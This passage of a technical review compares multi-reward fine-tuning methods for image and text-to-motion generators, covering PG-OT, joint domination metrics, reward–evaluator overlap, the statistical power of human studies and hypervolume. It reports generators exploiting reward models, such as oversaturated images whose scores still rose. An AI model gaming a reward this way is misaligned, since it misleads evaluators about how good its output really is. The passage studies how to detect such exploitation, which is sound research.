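Suppose two new images score (0.1, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1), and the front consists of (0.4, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.4). If each image is matched to its nearer point, the squared distances add up to 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. The opposite matching gives 1.30, so the program chooses the first. In practice, it also blends the matches slightly to make them easier to compute. Optimal transport has to use every point on the front, so the images can't all move towards the same compromise.

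These targets give training a stopping point, which the open-ended loss lacks. The original model has already reached these scores, so aiming for them discourages large departures from it. But squared distances depend on each reward's units, so unless the program rescales them, a difference of 0.1 on ICT counts 10,000 times as much as a difference of 0.001 on HP.

PG-OT also removes reward models that the generator exploits. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o compares the generator's images with examples of exploitation for each reward. If it detects exploitation, PG-OT drops the reward model responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases. In the main run, PG-OT removed HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600.

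From step 800, PG-OT trained on ICT and HP alone. It also replaced the fixed front with moving targets, pulling each image towards others in the current batch that dominated it. This stage has no fixed ceiling, so it depends on ICT and HP being hard to exploit.

In the early failure, HPS caused oversaturated colours and vertical stripes even though three other reward models were in use, which is evidence that having several rewards is not enough by itself. The paper also tracks one prompt in a run where human experts saw exploitation from step 200. Between steps 100 and 500, the scores from the two most accurate reward models rose despite the damage, ICT from 0.784 to 0.866 and HP from 0.7792 to 0.7804. The score from CLIP, the least accurate model, fell from 0.288 to 0.159.

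### Joint domination and joint collapse

An average can hide images that gain on one reward and lose on another. The paper therefore introduces the Joint Domination Rate (JDR), the share of images that dominate the original model's image for the same prompt. The Joint Collapse Rate (JCR) is the share that the original's image dominates:

$$\mathrm{JDR}_K=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1(R_i\succ R_{i,b}),\qquad \mathrm{JCR}_K=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1(R_{i,b}\succ R_i)$$

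$R_i$ holds the $K$ scores of image $i$, $R_{i,b}$ holds those of the original model's image, and $\succ$ means "dominates". If every comparison were an independent coin toss, JDR would be 25% with two rewards and 6.25% with four.

The ICT and HP columns in the table show how often an image scores higher than the original's on each reward. JDR₂ uses only ICT and HP, while JDR₄ and JCR₄ use all four rewards. All figures are percentages.

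| Training | ICT | HP | JDR₂ | JDR₄ | JCR₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 52.45 | 90.26 | 36.15 | 13.73 | 4.11 |
| HPS alone | 50.12 | 41.67 | 20.77 | 8.03 | 3.06 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 51.10 | 52.08 | 26.59 | 12.68 | 3.19 |
| Best weighted sum for JDR₂ | 51.96 | 57.23 | 29.53 | 12.44 | 3.74 |
| Merged copies, equal shares | 50.55 | 54.17 | 27.02 | 11.15 | 3.74 |
| PG-OT | 56.43 | 85.23 | 47.98 | 17.10 | 2.39 |

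PG-OT did best on all three joint measures, but about 80% of its images gained on some of the four rewards and lost on others.

JDR does add information that the separate win rates lack. If gains on ICT and HP were independent, JDR₂ would be about 47% for the model trained on HP alone and 48% for PG-OT. PG-OT matches that estimate, but the HP-only model reaches only 36%, so it often improved HP on the same images where ICT got worse.

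HP alone also had a higher JDR₂ than any weighted sum of all four rewards, so adding three more rewards in this way made the joint result worse. In another test, with fixed fronts, letting GPT-4o remove weak reward models raised JDR₄ from 7.35% to 14.89% and lowered JCR₄ from 7.23% to 4.29%. JDR₄ still counts the removed rewards, so the images improved on all four rewards more often when fewer rewards guided the training.

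PG-OT has an advantage on JDR₂ because its last stage trains on ICT and HP, the same two rewards that JDR₂ measures. A weighted sum of only those two would have been a fairer baseline, but the paper doesn't include one. If ICT and HP can both rise while images get worse, a high JDR₂ doesn't rule out exploitation.

The human study is more independent. Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts and preferred PG-OT to the original model 76.34% of the time. Its win rate was 79.57% against one of the weighted sums, but only 61.29% against training on HP alone.

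### How independent are motion rewards?

None of these experiments used a motion generator, but motion rewards can also share errors. MotionRL computes its text and quality rewards from the same embedding of the generated motion. The text reward depends on that embedding's distance from the caption's embedding, and the quality reward depends on its distance from the recording's. If a slipping foot doesn't change the motion's embedding, neither reward penalizes the slip. A strange motion can also score well on both rewards if its embedding is close to those of the caption and the recording.

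Geometry limits how much the two distances can differ:

$$\Big|\,\lVert f_{\text{motion}}-f_{\text{text}}\rVert-\lVert f_{\text{motion}}-f_{\text{recorded}}\rVert\,\Big|\le\lVert f_{\text{text}}-f_{\text{recorded}}\rVert$$

If a caption and its recording had the same embedding, the two rewards would be identical. But with the encoders of Guo and colleagues, the two embeddings are about as far apart as MotionRL's motions are from their captions, so the rewards can still differ on many motions. Encoders that match captions to recordings more closely would limit how much the rewards can differ, so a better text reward could make the quality reward less useful as a check.

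MotionRL's third reward, MotionCritic, is a separate network trained on human choices, so its errors probably overlap less with those of the encoders. The rewards in *MotionRFT* share one encoder, so each probably guards less well against exploitation of the others.

*HY-Motion 1.0* pairs a text encoder with hand-written penalties, and the two should fail in quite different ways. A motion with a stiff torso might still score well on both, so a preference model would be more useful as a third reward than a second text encoder.

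Hong and colleagues' test with pairs of images would be easy to adapt to motion. Researchers could take a few hundred recordings and make a copy of each with a known fault, such as a sliding foot, a frozen torso or a missing jump. They could then count how often each reward scores the clean version higher, which would show which faults each reward can detect and which faults they all miss.

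## How can one tell whether the balance has improved?

To show that fine-tuning has improved the balance between text adherence and motion quality, researchers have to measure both with something other than the rewards. This is difficult on HumanML3D because R-Precision and FID use the encoders of Guo and colleagues, and the rewards often use the same encoders or closely related ones.

### When the reward resembles the test

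MotionRL has the most direct overlap because two of its rewards use those encoders. For *MotionRFT*, Tan and colleagues trained a new encoder, but it also learned to match HumanML3D motions with captions, so it may share some of the same errors. The overlap is closer in their test of Tencent's generator. They trained an evaluator for the generator's pose format and based it on ReAlign, whose training losses they had also used for their reward model.

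Motions from the fine-tuned generators score higher than real recordings on both evaluators. The best version of MLD++ has a Top-1 R-Precision of 0.603, against 0.511 for recordings, and Tencent's generator reaches 0.634, against 0.588. The generated motions may be clearer than the recordings, fine-tuning may have added details that the encoders associate with a caption but viewers don't, or both. A score above the recordings doesn't prove that the generator exploited a reward, because MLD++ already scored above them before reinforcement learning.

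*DiMo* suggests a further cause. The evaluator recognises motions more easily if they resemble its training data. A generator trained on the same data tends to produce such motions, whereas the recordings in the test set are new to the evaluator.

A matching test with human raters could separate these explanations. Each rater would watch one clip and pick its caption from four similar ones. For each caption, some raters would see the recording and others the generated motion. If raters found the right caption more often for the generated motions, those motions would be clearer than the recordings. If only the encoders matched the generated motions more accurately, the generator would have learned to suit the encoders. A small gain for people and a large one for the encoders would suggest both.

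*DiMo* includes a simpler test. Raters saw a prompt with two or three clips in random order, without the generators' names, and picked the clip that best fitted the text. Each comparison with recordings used 200 samples, and the comparison of three generators used 1,060.

| Motions from | Top-1 R-Precision | FID | Chosen over the recording | Chosen among three generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 0.511 | 0.002 | – | – |
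| MotionGPT | 0.492 | 0.232 | – | 27.6% |
| MotionGPT-3 | 0.553 | 0.208 | 26% | 32.8% |
| DiMo | 0.528 | 0.047 | 40% | 39.6% |

MotionGPT-3 has the highest R-Precision in the table, but raters preferred the recordings about three times out of four. So for these two generators, a score above the recordings did not mean clearer motions. For the fine-tuned MLD++, it still could, because Tan and colleagues' raters compared a fine-tuned MLD with the original MLD, not with recordings.

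### A reward its makers decided not to use

DiMo also tests how much an evaluator-like reward helps. By default, a frozen copy of the model writes a caption for each generated motion, and the reward is the similarity between that caption and the true one. The comparison reward comes from a separate pair of encoders trained in much the same way as the evaluator.

| Training | Top-1 R-Precision | Top-3 R-Precision | FID |
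|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.528 | 0.818 | 0.050 |
| Default reward | 0.528 | 0.818 | 0.047 |
| Evaluator-like reward | 0.526 | 0.821 | 0.041 |

The evaluator-like reward gave the best FID, but the team sensibly kept the other reward as the default to keep optimisation and evaluation separate. The default reward also has a weakness, since the generator could learn to produce motions that its own captioner describes well but people don't recognise.

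The differences are small, and the reward that resembles the evaluator slightly lowered Top-1 R-Precision. So overlap between the reward and the evaluator doesn't always produce a large gain, or a gain on the expected score.

### Does a better FID mean better motion?

In DiMo's human study, FID ranked the recordings and the three generators in the same order as the raters did, but R-Precision did not. FID did better here than its reputation would suggest. Liu and colleagues cite contrary experiments, from work on the generator BAMM (Pinyoanuntapong and colleagues, 2024), in which a better FID did not necessarily mean motion that people preferred.

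The two findings are compatible. DiMo's raters judged how well a motion matched the text, and the generators they compared differed widely in FID. In the study by Voas and colleagues, FID also tracked ratings of faithfulness much better than ratings of naturalness. FID may therefore be good enough to distinguish a weak generator from a strong one, but a fall from 0.050 to 0.047 is poor evidence that people would see an improvement.

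### How large a difference can a human study detect?

Human judgements don't depend on the encoders, but some studies are too small or include too few questions to show whether the balance improved. The table includes *MixiMotion* (2026), which introduces a generator that produces a motion in a single step.

| Study | Prompts | Raters | What they judged | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 30 | 4–6 per comparison | One overall verdict: win, loss or draw | Other generators |
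| Tan and colleagues | 100 | 5 per motion | Text match, fidelity, coherence over time | The original MLD |
| *HY-Motion 1.0* | Over 2,000 | Not given | Instruction-following and quality, each from 1 to 5 | Four other generators |
| *MixiMotion* | 300 | 25 | Text match, naturalness and overall quality, each from 1 to 5 | Three other generators |

Suppose a study compares two generators on 30 prompts, with one verdict per prompt. If the generators are equally good, each should win about 15. One has to win at least 21 (70%) for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A generator that people truly prefer 75% of the time would reach 21 wins in about four out of five such studies, while one they prefer 60% of the time would do so in fewer than one in five.

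| Prompts | Win rate needed to rule out chance | True win rate that a study detects four times out of five |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70% | 75% |
| 100 | 61% | 65% |
| 300 | 56% | 58% |
| 2,000 | 52% | 53% |

Asking several people about each prompt helps less than it seems, because they are watching the same two clips. With $n$ prompts, $m$ raters per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between their answers, the number of independent judgements is roughly

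$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 30 prompts, five raters and a correlation of 0.5, the 150 answers carry about as much information as 50 independent ones. Such a study would reliably detect a difference only if the true win rate were about 69% or higher. Draws reduce the effective number of answers further. If ten of the 30 prompts end in a draw, one generator has to win 15 of the remaining 20.

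MotionRL's study could therefore detect a large lead over an older generator, but not the effect of one extra reward. Adding the preference reward, for example, would give an estimated win rate of only 50.7% to about 57%. Reliably detecting a 57% win rate takes about 400 prompts, and detecting a 50.7% win rate takes about 40,000.

Tan and colleagues used more prompts and asked raters about three qualities separately, which is better for judging a balance. They argue that their fine-tuned model's lead on all three shows real improvement rather than exploitation of the reward. The study supports this for fine-tuning as a whole. But the example motions in the paper come from the version trained on a single reward, so the raters may not have seen motions from the version with four weighted terms. Even if they did, comparing that version with the original MLD wouldn't show whether the extra terms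 helped.

Rating motion quality and instruction-following separately can reveal changes that a single overall verdict would hide. When Tencent's team enlarged its model from 0.05 to 0.46 billion parameters, the average rating rose by 0.35 for motion quality but only 0.10 for instruction-following. A single verdict would have shown only that the larger model won more often.

However, ratings from different studies aren't comparable. In *HY-Motion 1.0*, Tencent's 0.46-billion-parameter model, which it planned to release as the "Lite" version, scored 3.20 out of 5 for instruction-following and 3.26 for quality. In *MixiMotion*, the Lite version scored 4.48 out of 5 for text match and 4.52 for naturalness. The two studies used different prompts, raters and rival generators, and any of these differences can shift a rating by a whole point.

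The *MixiMotion* study is one of the more informative. It hid the generators' names, randomised the order of the clips and reported a standard error for every average. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters, was 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Its own generator came second to the Lite version, with 4.32 for text match, and the team had little reason to bias the study towards a rival.

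Smaller details of a survey's design can also affect its results. In a survey for *VideoMDM* (2026), which trains motion generators from 2D data, 52 people each judged 20 pairs of clips. Each clip's side of the screen was random, and nobody could vote until both clips had finished playing. The survey also showed a real video of the action. This helps people who don't know the exercise, but it may lead voters to favour the clip that copies the video most closely, even if the other fits the prompt equally well.

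The choice of prompts also affects the result. Liu and colleagues, like Tan and colleagues, took their prompts from HumanML3D's test set, which resembles the training data. Mao and colleagues used unfamiliar prompts, and people's ranking was the reverse of the FID ranking. *T2MBench* (2026) provides prompts from outside the usual training data and found that current generators are especially weak on fine details.

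### A blind comparison without numbers of raters

Companies now publish human comparisons as well. In October 2026, Viggle released technical details of JST-2 Motion, which generates full-body motion from text or video. According to *Viggle 发布 JST‑2 Motion* (杨, 2026), a news report in Chinese, raters compared JST-2 Motion blind with two other text-to-motion generators across eight types of scene, including everyday movement, gestures, fighting and dance. All the motions appeared on the same untextured body, so a character's looks couldn't influence the raters. JST-2 Motion got an overall score of 80.0% against HY-Motion 1.0 and 74.8% against Cartwheel Swing.

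The report doesn't give the number of raters or prompts, or explain how draws count toward the overall score. If the score is a plain win rate from 30 prompts, the true rate could be between about 63% and 90%. Gestures were among JST-2 Motion's best categories, but part of that lead may come from the skeleton format. Tencent's generator uses a skeleton without hand joints, so fine-tuning could not make it produce finger motion.

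Viggle also acknowledges that feet slide slightly when they land or lift, and that prompts give limited control over direction, transitions and rhythm. A model can have all of these faults and still get an overall score of 80%, which is another reason to ask about text adherence and motion quality separately.

### Asking a video model yes-or-no questions

Thousands of human ratings are expensive, so Tencent's team also used an automatic check called Structured Semantic Alignment Evaluation (SSAE). It turns each prompt into yes-or-no questions. For "a person swings their arm while shooting a soccer ball", the questions might ask whether the figure kicks, whether an arm swings, and whether the movement looks like a shot at a ball. A video model such as Gemini-2.5-Pro answers them from the rendered motion. The score is the share of correct answers over all the prompts.

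This check has two advantages over R-Precision. It doesn't use encoders trained on HumanML3D, and it shows which part of a prompt the generator missed. For the diagonal walk, separate questions could cover the number of steps, the direction and the side. A motion that got only the side wrong would score 67%.

The table compares SSAE with the human ratings of instruction-following for the same generators.

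| Generator | Human rating | SSAE |
|---|---|---|
| HY-Motion 1.0 | 3.24 | 78.6% |
| MoMask | 2.31 | 58.0% |
| DART | 2.31 | 42.7% |
| GoToZero | 2.19 | 52.7% |
| LoM | 2.17 | 48.9% |

The correlation between human ratings and SSAE scores is 0.90 across all five generators, but practically zero without HY-Motion 1.0. People rated MoMask and DART the same, yet their SSAE scores differ by more than 15 percentage points. This doesn't prove that SSAE fails, because the four weaker generators have such similar human ratings that there is little to predict. But the overall agreement depends on one generator with a large lead, and two versions of the same generator with different reward weights would probably be much closer together.

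The correct answer to every example question is "yes", so a video model that tends to answer "yes" would give every generator a high score. Adding questions whose correct answer is "no", such as whether the person steps to the left, would reveal this bias. SSAE also measures only text adherence, so a motion can get a perfect score even if a planted foot slides across the floor.

*Video Models are Excellent Motion Models* (2026) uses a vision-language model to compare two anonymous motions on the same skeleton, once for text match and once for naturalness. People also judge the motions. The vision-language model is no longer an independent check if a similar model supplies the reward, as GPT-4Vision did in AToM.

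### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Even perfect measurements of two generators may not show which method balances rewards better. If one generator has more text adherence and the other has more motion quality, the difference may come from the weights that their makers happened to choose. A fair comparison therefore covers several balances for each method:

1. Train each method with the same number of weight settings, starting from the same generator.
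2. Save copies during training and estimate each copy's KL divergence from the reference model.
3. From every run, take the copy closest to a chosen KL divergence.
4. Plot text adherence against motion quality, with one point per setting, and repeat for other KL divergences.

With three rewards, step 4 needs a plot for each pair.

The KL divergence matters because the balance also changes during training. Suppose that under two methods, text adherence rises from 0.60 to 0.70 and motion quality falls from 0.70 to 0.62 as the KL divergence grows from 5 to 20. Stopping one method at 5 and the other at 20 would make them appear to balance the rewards differently, even though the only difference is how far each policy had moved from the starting model.

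The KL divergence of a token-by-token generator is easy to estimate from generated motions. For a diffusion model that adds fresh noise at each step, the sum of the divergences of the individual steps gives an upper limit on the divergence of the finished motions. Equal KL divergence is a fair basis for comparing two ways of combining rewards under the same training algorithm, but it is less useful for comparing different algorithms, which can reach the same gain at very different divergences.

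Hypervolume turns each curve into one number. With two rewards, it is the area that a method's points dominate, measured from a reference point $(a_1,a_2)$ that is worse than all of them. If the undominated points run from the highest first reward to the lowest, the area is

$$H=\sum_i\,(r_{1,i}-a_1)\,(r_{2,i}-r_{2,i-1}),\qquad r_{2,0}=a_2$$

Suppose method X reaches (0.9, 0.3), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.9) for text adherence and motion quality, and method Y reaches (0.8, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8). No point dominates another. Measured from (0, 0), X has an area of 0.27 + 0.18 + 0.09 = 0.54 and Y has 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55. But the result depends on the reference point:

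| Reference point | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| (0, 0) | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| (−1, −1) | 3.34 | 3.15 |

A distant reference point favours X because extreme points then add more area. The original generator's scores are a sensible choice, because then only weight settings that improve on both scores add to the area. Researchers should fix the reference point before they see the results. Changing a reward's units doesn't affect the comparison, because it multiplies both areas by the same factor. Adding weight settings can increase an area but never reduce it, so both methods need the same number of them.

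Hypervolume can't detect exploitation if its axes are the training rewards, because a generator that raises a reward model's score without producing better motions still gets a larger area. Human ratings would be better axes, but they take a lot of work to collect. Comparing two methods at five settings each, with 300 prompts and three raters per motion, would require 9,000 viewings, with two ratings for each.

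Among the motion studies, Mao and colleagues came closest to producing such a curve by testing five weight settings for InstructMotion. Only two of the five are on the Pareto front for Top-1 R-Precision and FID. One uses the text reward alone, and the other uses the largest text weight they combined with the recording reward. Both scores are computed with the encoders of Guo and colleagues, so human ratings might give a different front.

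### What a convincing paper would contain

- A weighted sum as the baseline, with the same starting generator, rewards, training algorithm and amount of training, and several random seeds for both methods.
- Scores from an evaluator that shares neither training data nor design with any reward, including its scores for real recordings.
- A blind human study with several hundred randomly chosen prompts, some of them unfamiliar, and separate questions about text adherence and motion quality. Recordings should be among the competitors.
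- The number of raters, their agreement and the share of draws.
- Trade-off curves at equal KL divergence, with the reference point for any hypervolume.
- The Joint Domination and Joint Collapse Rates against the original generator.
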